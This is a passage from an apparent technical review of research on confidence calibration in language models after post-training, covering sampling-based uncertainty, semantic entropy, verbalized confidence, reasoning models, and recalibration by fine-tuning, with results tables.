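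Larger models did better. With ReEval, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.044 for the 72B version. Replacing Proj's linear map with a more complex one lowered average ECE only from 0.138 to 0.123 on three of the datasets, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. On TriviaQA, it cut Qwen's ECE from 0.139 to 0.050 but raised Llama's from 0.039 to 0.153.

Proj also transferred well between datasets. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one free-text dataset and tested it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, while the ECE of temperature scaling with labels rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling started from a much lower error, and in the Llama results it still had the lower average ECE after transfer, at roughly 0.15 to 0.18 compared with about 0.20 for Proj.

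### Outside information and the model's own state

ReEval and Proj have similar error rates, but they provide different evidence about the tuned model. ReEval uses a second model's assessment, so it could produce good confidence scores even if post-training had erased every trace of uncertainty from the tuned model. Its success therefore doesn't show what the tuned model retains.

Proj takes the tuned model's own hidden state as input. Its map can't store the answers to test questions that weren't in its training data, so anything it gets right about a particular question has to come from that state. Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training".

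The map itself complicates this conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, W has about 17 million parameters, all trained to imitate the base model. The map could learn the base model's general level of confidence and lower the tuned model's confidence to match. This would reduce ECE without extracting any new information about individual questions.

Brier scores on MMLU are a better test, because DACA and Proj score the same answers and DACA can only rescale the tuned model's probabilities. For Llama, Proj's Brier score was 0.150 and DACA's was 0.180. DACA's ECE was only 0.047, so poor calibration can hardly explain a gap that large. Proj must have separated right answers from wrong ones better, which suggests that the hidden state contains information missing from the letter probabilities. Proj's advantage was smaller for OLMo (0.177 against 0.190) and reversed for Qwen (0.166 against 0.162).

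The DACA and BaseCal papers also show that answers above a chosen confidence threshold are more accurate after correction. This is weaker evidence of better separation, because if all the confidence scores are lowered, fewer answers pass the threshold, and those that still pass are more likely to be right even if their order hasn't changed. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of answers before and after correction.

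### Missing base models and long reasoning

Both versions of BaseCal need the base model's weights. Proj uses the full base model only during training, but afterwards it still needs the base model's output layer and the tuned model's hidden states. This rules out closed models such as GPT-4o. DACA can use another company's base model, but only when both models choose from the same small set of options.

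Long reasoning is a more serious problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models that reason step by step before answering. It measured the corresponding base model's confidence in the final answer alone and in the whole response, including the reasoning.

When the base model wasn't shown the reasoning, it often assigned correct answers a very low probability. On GSM8K, the tuned models were right about 91% of the time, yet the calibration error was 0.81, which is possible only if the base model's confidence was far too low. This is unsurprising, since the right number is hard to predict without the reasoning.

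Including the reasoning reduced the calibration error but made the ranking worse. Averaged over five datasets, AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.43 for the five models, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the base model's token probabilities don't reflect correctness here because long reasoning differs too much from the text it was trained on. An average over hundreds of tokens also depends mostly on routine steps and only slightly on the final answer.

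Agreement among 100 answers sampled from the tuned models themselves was much more informative, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85 on the same models and datasets.

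## Does sampling many answers recover the lost uncertainty?

Sampling many answers recovers some of the lost uncertainty. Disagreement among a tuned model's answers to the same question is often a good sign that the model is wrong. But the share of samples that agree is usually too high to use as the probability that the answer is correct, because the samples come from the tuned model's overconfident distribution.

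### From samples to a confidence score

The simplest method is to draw several answers to a question, merge those that mean the same thing, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence in that answer. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Merging the first two gives Canberra a confidence of 0.7, whereas counting exact wordings would give it only 0.4.

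Small samples make this score noisy. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Small samples also bias the score upwards, because it uses whichever group turns out largest, and that group is often larger partly by chance. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger group averages 62% of ten samples and 56% of fifty.

Numbers can be merged by comparing their text, but sentences are harder to merge. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this judgment, and it matched human labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA. Grouping mistakes can create false uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example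 of a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. The method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

### Semantic entropy

The largest share ignores how the other answers are spread. *Semantic entropy* takes all the groups into account. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group c to get p(c), and then compute

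SE = −Σ p(c)·log p(c)

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two leaves groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

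Farquhar and colleagues add a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples as p(c), so it also works for closed models that return only text. For the ten answers about Australia, the shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80.

An ECE for semantic entropy is meaningful only if each entropy is first converted into a probability of being right, and it then depends on the conversion as well as the entropies. With ten samples, entropy ranges from 0 when they all agree to 2.3 when they all differ. The same level of agreement can also give different entropies: if seven of the ten agree, the entropy is 0.61 when the other three agree with each other and 0.94 when they all differ. The dependence on conversion applies to the ECE of 0.24 that Tan and colleagues report for semantic entropy in their BaseCal experiments, with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

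AUROC can be computed without this conversion. Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's OPT base models. For the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Counting the groups alone gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.9 groups when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

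Farquhar and colleagues tested six tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats each wording as a different answer. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Samples from these tuned models still contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong. But the experiment included no base versions, so it can't show how much information post-training had removed.

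### Why agreement inherits the overconfidence

Sampling adds no information beyond the model's token probabilities when the answer is a single token. If a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.95, the share of samples that are B will approach 0.95 as more are drawn. On the MMLU questions that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used, sampling letters from the tuned Gemma 3 4B with the plain prompt would eventually reproduce its ECE of 0.384, but would take much more compute than reading the probabilities directly.

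Common sampling settings can make the overconfidence worse. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked answers best when they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so a token with a probability of 0.92 appears every time. These settings may be fine for ranking answers, but they distort the share of samples that give an answer when that share is meant to be a probability. Sampling at a temperature above 1 lowers confidence, but this is temperature scaling again and still requires choosing a temperature.

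Sampling has more to offer when answers are longer. It merges paraphrases, and it also shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning that leads to it. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(r)·P(answer | r)

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem end in 42 and 40% end in 36. By the end of each attempt, the reasoning has already determined the answer, so the token probabilities from a single attempt give a confidence of 0.99 in whichever number it reached. Repeated sampling instead gives 0.6 for 42 and 0.4 for 36. This may be why agreement among samples worked much better than token probabilities when Zollo and colleagues tested models that reason at length.

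### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

If sampling merely reflects the model's distribution, it should work well for a model whose distribution is calibrated. Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of the next token, not of the meaning of a whole answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it could also produce calibration about meaning.

Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3, would reduce the average log loss by

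0.6·log(6/7) + 0.4·log(4/3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, can reduce the loss. They then assume that if such an adjustment were easy to learn, the model would already have learned it during pretraining.

The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so the model can make it only if it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but less so for a mathematics problem that takes several steps to solve. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it reasons first. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because none of them minimizes log loss. SFT does, so the prediction still holds after SFT if the test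 questions resemble the training data.

As a check on the mechanism, they trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the adapter predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The adapters did worst on chain-of-thought answers, where the model writes out its reasoning first, and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model. Calibration was also poor in those cases. The check needs no answer key, but all 15 results come from one model family and one dataset.

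### Base and tuned models compared

The main experiment covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. It included base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). Nakkiran and colleagues put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a bare answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, chain-of-thought reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and checked whether the most common answer was right. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

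Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. Many tuned models were overconfident.

The results for Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the difference can be:

| Model | Base, sentence | Tuned, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
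| Qwen3 4B | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

When the models answered in a sentence, the calibration error rose from about 0.02 before tuning to about 0.5 after, so even 50 samples did not restore the base model's calibration. For bare answers, the tuned models had errors of 0.94 or more. An error that large requires almost unanimous samples and an accuracy of about 6% at most, which suggests something went wrong with the answer format. Nakkiran and colleagues note that Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and they discarded replies that were too long, so the remaining replies may not have been representative.

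With chain-of-thought reasoning, the order reverses and the tuned models have the lower error. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident, while tuned models on this dataset were mostly overconfident. Sharpening could produce this result by raising confidence from well below the right level to somewhat above it. A lower error after post-training therefore does not always mean that the model's uncertainty was preserved.

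The base models are underconfident partly because the most common answer's share of the samples is used as the confidence in that answer. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share was often modest. If 20 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 30 scatter across different wrong ones, the share of 0.4 accurately estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, but it is much too low as a confidence that the most common answer is right.

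Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version that had also been through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Tulu 3's ECE, measured using letter probabilities, also jumped after DPO. The paper's abstract says that "RL instruction-tuning systematically breaks this calibration", but its closest comparison involves DPO, and the theory only removes a reason to expect calibration, without predicting that every tuned model will lose it.

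### Showing a model its own samples

Another way to use the samples is to put them in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues drew five answers to a question at temperature 1, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and then measured P(True) for one of them.

For a question about the third US president, the list of sampled answers might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The list lets a model evaluating Monroe compare that answer with the others, rather than judge it alone, and shows that Jefferson came up more often.

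The list of sampled answers clearly improved self-evaluation on tasks with short answers: arithmetic, TriviaQA and Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. It helped less with programming problems and worked solutions to GSM8K. Long solutions can differ in many places, which may make them harder to compare. The best Brier scores came from combining the list with 20 solved examples. These were all base models, so the result doesn't show that the same prompt would help after RLHF.

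In the tuned models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, grouping the sampled answers and computing their semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than P(True), which asks the model to judge an answer. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for P(True). Their version of P(True) also listed the sampled answers and included up to 20 labelled examples where they fit. The gap may be smaller for larger models, since P(True) seemed to improve with size.

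### Errors that repeat

Agreement between sampled answers is a sign of correctness only if right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every sample, and measuring confidence by agreement then gives that mistake full confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training models to avoid this by rewarding right answers that agree with the other samples and wrong answers that don't.

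In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these *self-consistent errors*. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They measured how well several methods separate right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that vary between samples. The tests used four tuned models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (school science).

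| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is close to zero, as low as for the model's surest right answers. Many right answers come with some disagreement, so these errors can have lower entropy than they do, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The drop in the other two methods is more informative because neither depends on agreement. It suggests that self-consistent errors are harder to detect in general, though the hidden states still gave the classifier a useful signal.

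Tan and colleagues also counted self-consistent errors and errors that varied across samples in nine tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. Sampling therefore misses a greater share of the errors that larger models make.

The exact counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 1, fifteen samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and all fifteen would be wrong about 83% of the time. Post-training that sharpens a model's probabilities has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so it could make a model repeat the same error where its errors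 would otherwise vary. The experiment included no base models, so it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Tan and colleagues do not determine the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

A second model can catch some of these errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer, trained another classifier on that model's hidden states, and combined the two classifiers' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

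## Does asking the model how sure it is give a better estimate?

Asking can give a better estimate, mainly with large closed models and short factual questions. In the best-known experiment, the probabilities GPT-3.5 stated with its answers were closer to its real accuracy than the agreement among ten sampled answers was. In later tests on open-weight models, stated confidence was mostly no better than the probabilities of the answer letters, and sometimes much worse. Even when asking lowers ECE, it often does little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

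### Ways of asking

With the simplest prompt, the researcher asks the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. With a second kind, the model chooses from a fixed list of phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and the researcher converts the chosen phrase into a number. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. The first used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they associated with each phrase. The second used the model's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen that phrase, which is a form of relabelling and requires known answers.

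A prompt can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researcher keeps the most probable one. If only one guess can be right, the probabilities should add up to no more than 1, though nothing enforces this limit. A model that gives its second guess 0.3 should therefore give its first at most 0.7. Asking for several guesses is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before they answer.

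P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True", so the model doesn't write a number. For closed models that return only text, Tian and colleagues estimated this probability by asking the model repeatedly.

Prompts that ask a model how sure it is all query the same tuned model. A written "95%" is output like any other, so training with a reward model that scores confident statements higher can raise that number.

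### The early result with GPT-3.5

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the baseline was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the ECEs for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
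|---|---|---|---|
| Ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted by accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA, asking the model to state a single probability halved the expected calibration error (ECE). On SciQ this hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from asking for more guesses. Calibration on TruthfulQA stayed poor even with four guesses. P(True) did worse than sampling on all three datasets.

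Calibration depended heavily on the wording and timing of the request. Asking for a probability in a second message, after the model had answered, raised ECE from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. Asking for a step-by-step explanation first did not help.

Most of the gain was in the scale of the confidence. On SciQ, four guesses cut ECE by three-quarters compared with ten samples, but AUC, which is higher when confidence picks out the right answers, only rose from 0.752 to 0.763. The Brier scores after temperature scaling were close, at 0.209 and 0.223. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, one stated probability lowered ECE from 0.078 to 0.024, but its Brier score after scaling was slightly worse than the samples' (0.084 against 0.077). These comparisons are rough because each method can select a different answer, and AUC and the Brier score both depend partly on accuracy.

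Temperature scaling reduced ECE on SciQ only to 0.180 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples, compared with 0.084 for one stated probability. A likely reason is that ten matching samples give a confidence of exactly 1, which temperature scaling can't change, though it can adjust a stated probability such as 0.9.

The benefit varied between models. Claude 2 gained about as much as GPT-3.5. For Claude 1, a single stated probability raised the ECE on SciQ from 0.216 to 0.265. Llama-2-70B-Chat, the only open-weight model in the study, had lower ECEs with stated probabilities on all three datasets, but on TriviaQA its Brier score after scaling rose from 0.156 to 0.186. Its stated probabilities were closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

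### A few high, round numbers

Stated confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, partly because models use so few values. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551. GPT-4 did better, with an ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, but its separation was still weak.

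A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, although its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

Xiong and colleagues also compared asking with sampling. These are averages for GPT-3.5 over five question sets:

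| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with reasoning and a stated confidence | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Several guesses with a probability each | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five samples with reasoning | 0.187 | 0.730 |

This fits the earlier finding that listing several guesses can match or beat sampling on ECE. Sampling was better at finding errors, especially in arithmetic, where its AUROC on GSM8K reached 0.927.

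The two approaches can be combined. A method called Pair-Rank takes five responses that each list several guesses and estimates probabilities from the order of the guesses. It assumes that answer A appears above answer B with probability P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)), and finds the values of P that best fit the observed orders. If the only answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney", and "Canberra" ranks higher in four of the five responses, the fitted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. For GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 over six question sets, compared with 0.120 for agreement alone, and nearly the same AUROC (0.676 compared with 0.669). Pair-Rank uses only the ranking and not the stated numbers, although Xiong and colleagues count these results as a benefit of stated confidence.

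Confidence expressed in words has similar limits. Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express certainty or doubt in their own words while answering MMLU questions. Confident answers were right more often than hedged ones (53% versus 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were still wrong.

### Why later tests look worse

Luo and colleagues used the stated-probability method as a baseline for their own work on recalibration. They compared it with the probabilities of the answer letters in four tuned models, averaging ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

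| Tuned model | Letter probabilities | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 11.2% |

Asking the model how sure it is improved the estimate slightly for Llama, made almost no difference for Qwen, and made it worse for the other two models. The Yi result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

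The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues look far worse. On MMLU, tuned models prompted in their chat format stated confidence percentages with ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71. The table gives averages over the same six pairs of models as before. The last column shows the results when the prompt puts the answer in the user's turn instead of the model's.

| Source of confidence | Base | Tuned, answer in the model's turn | Tuned, answer in the user's turn |
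|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.062 | 0.220 | |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase from a list | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Base models did better than tuned ones with every method, so asking did not get around the damage from post-training.

These results conflict with the 2023 results partly because the tests used different models. The strongest early gains were for GPT and Claude models, while the later tests mostly used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-2-70B-Chat had already shown a less consistent benefit in 2023.

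The studies also used different baselines. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with estimates from ten sampled answers, because their questions were open-ended and had no answer letters whose probabilities could be measured. Ten samples give only a coarse estimate, and letter probabilities on a multiple-choice exam are a much stronger baseline. Stated confidence can therefore do better than sampling in one study and worse than letter probabilities in another without the results contradicting each other.

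The two studies differ most in which answers the model has to rate. Tian and colleagues asked each model only about its own guesses and scored the most probable one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in any answer it is asked about and answers 75% of the questions correctly. Its ECE is 0.05 when scored on its own answers but 0.55 when scored on every option, because only 25% of the options are correct.

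Real models come close to this example. The four ratings for a question should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the model's turn. A total of 315% means an average rating of 79% for options that are right a quarter of the time, so the ECE must be at least 0.54. Letter probabilities can't have this problem once they are rescaled to add up to 1.

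Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence instead of using the number it would have written. They took the log-probability of every percentage from 0 to 100 after the question, subtracted its log-probability in a neutral prompt without the question, and chose the percentage with the highest result. Suppose "90%" has a probability of 0.50 in both prompts, while "97%" has 0.02 with the question and 0.005 without it. The method selects 97%, although a user would see 90% far more often. The correction is meant to remove a bias towards shorter labels, but it makes these values harder to compare with ordinary stated confidence.

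The 2023 study remains good evidence that some chat models can state useful probabilities for their own short answers. The later work shows that this doesn't extend to every tuned model or to judging each option separately.

### The ownership effect

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that varied who appeared to have given the answer being rated. The prompt placed the same option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. On average, the models were more confident when the option was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Moving it to the user's message lowered ECE by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively.

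This *ownership effect* varies greatly between models. Confidence changed by 35 points with percentages and 46 with phrases for Qwen3 30B, but by only 1.5 and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the changes were between 8 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, where the average reduction in ECE ranged from 6 to 18 points.

Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. The experiment put all four options into the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen, so the position of the text was enough to raise confidence.

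The wording may also have contributed. The paper describes the position of the answer as the only difference between the prompts, but the requests for a percentage or phrase also changed from "your answer" to "the answer". This makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the chat format and how much from the word "your".

A different experiment supports the role of ownership. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to their earlier answer when they could see it, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size. The experiment measured whether models changed their answers, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in stated confidence comes from ownership.

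Xiong and colleagues had already tried something similar, asking for the answer in one chat and the confidence in another. Of their prompts, this one gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement over simply asking.

### Hidden knowledge or a general discount?

The lower ECE has two possible explanations. The tuned model may be able to judge answers well but not show it when the answer is its own. Or putting the answer in the user's turn may lower the model's confidence in every answer, which improves the calibration of any overconfident model, even one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

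Much of the change in stated percentages looks like the models simply giving lower numbers. Giving every option 25% would yield a Brier score of 0.1875. Even with the answer in the user's turn, all six models did worse than that when stating percentages, averaging 0.352. P(True) averaged 0.208, although Llama 3.1 70B did much better, at 0.116.

The phrases used by the two Qwen models are the best case for hidden knowledge. For Qwen3 4B, moving the answer lowered the average rating by 0.416 and the Brier score from 0.476 to 0.060. A score that low is possible only if the phrases separate right options from wrong ones well. It also rules out a uniform discount. Subtracting the same amount d from every rating lowers the Brier score by

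d · (m₁ + m₂ − 0.5)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average ratings before and after. The ECE before the change was 0.545, so m₁ can't have been above 0.795, and the formula allows a reduction of at most 0.28. The actual reduction was 0.416.

This still doesn't prove that the models were better at telling right options from wrong ones in the user's turn. The ratings might already have been in nearly the right order, say 0.7 for wrong options and 1.0 for right ones, and the new prompt might only have spread them out. AUROC would distinguish the two cases, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report it. In their scatter plots of all the models together, one group of wrong options received ratings near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the model's own, which suggests better judgment, but right and wrong options otherwise mostly overlapped.

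The change of turn is easy to make and worth trying where only text is available. It is less useful where the letter probabilities are available, because their average ECE of 0.220 is lower than that of either stated-confidence measure after the change. Only P(True) has a lower average ECE.

### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering tend to give better confidence estimates than ordinary chat models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of similar size on six question sets. The reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for GLM-4, its non-reasoning counterpart. Their accuracy differed by only one point,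 so getting more answers right does not explain the improvement.

The reasoning itself seems to improve the model's confidence estimates. Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three examples of long reasoning and asked it to reason the same way. Without further training, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

They also edited the reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before asking for its confidence. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked raised ECE from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only expressions such as "maybe" and "I think" raised ECE to 0.109, but also raised AUROC to 0.837. After that second edit, the model almost always stated 95% or 65%, and these two values separated right answers from wrong ones well. The hedging words had lowered the model's stated confidence without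 helping it rank right answers above wrong ones.

The advantage depends on the task and the training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated on problems that need reasoning. On factual questions, small models that had learned to reason through SFT were often worse calibrated than ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than chat models and still be badly overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model. The models typically stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. More reasoning improved calibration when it produced more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between low and high effort and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA,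 where thinking longer rarely supplies a missing fact, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by more. Among questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, high effort raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 points and Claude's by 2.

Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. If models were overconfident mainly because the answer was their own, this should have helped every model, but a neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. Asking the model to look for flaws lowered ECE for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, mostly on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The instruction to be critical evidently mattered more than the fresh session.

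More recent models still mostly state a few high confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5, and wrong answers received the same few high values as right ones.

Qwen3-8B averaged 59.3% accuracy on eight mathematics sets and 45.4% on eight sets of general questions, with ECEs of 0.344 and 0.469. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 94% on the mathematics sets and 92% on the general ones, so confidence barely fell while accuracy fell by 14 points. The AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.657 show that stated confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it didn't reflect how much harder the general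 questions were for the model.

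## Can further training restore calibration?

Further training can restore calibration on questions like those in the training data, usually with little loss of accuracy. Whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of task is much less certain, because most experiments train and test on similar material.

Some methods repair a finished model's calibration by training it on questions with known answers. Others change the reward so that preference training or RLVR damages calibration less. A few teach the model the separate skill of stating a confidence that matches how often it is right.

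### Fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions

The simplest repair is to train with log loss again. Xiao and colleagues (2025) took four models trained with RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The loss was −log p(correct letter). They call this *calibration-aware fine-tuning* (CFT), but the loss has no calibration term, so it is ordinary SFT on exam answers.

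Log loss can still reduce overconfidence because, unlike a reward for being right, it penalizes a confident error more than a hesitant one.

The table gives top-answer ECEs on 2,000 other questions from the same three sets ("exam") and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the training data did not include. The middle column in each group gives the results for temperature scaling.

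| Model | Exam, before | Exam, one T | Exam, CFT | ARC, before | ARC, one T | ARC, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the exam questions for all four models. On ARC, it was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, level for Tulu and slightly worse for Vicuna. Accuracy rose by one to four points on the exam questions and by two to nine on ARC.

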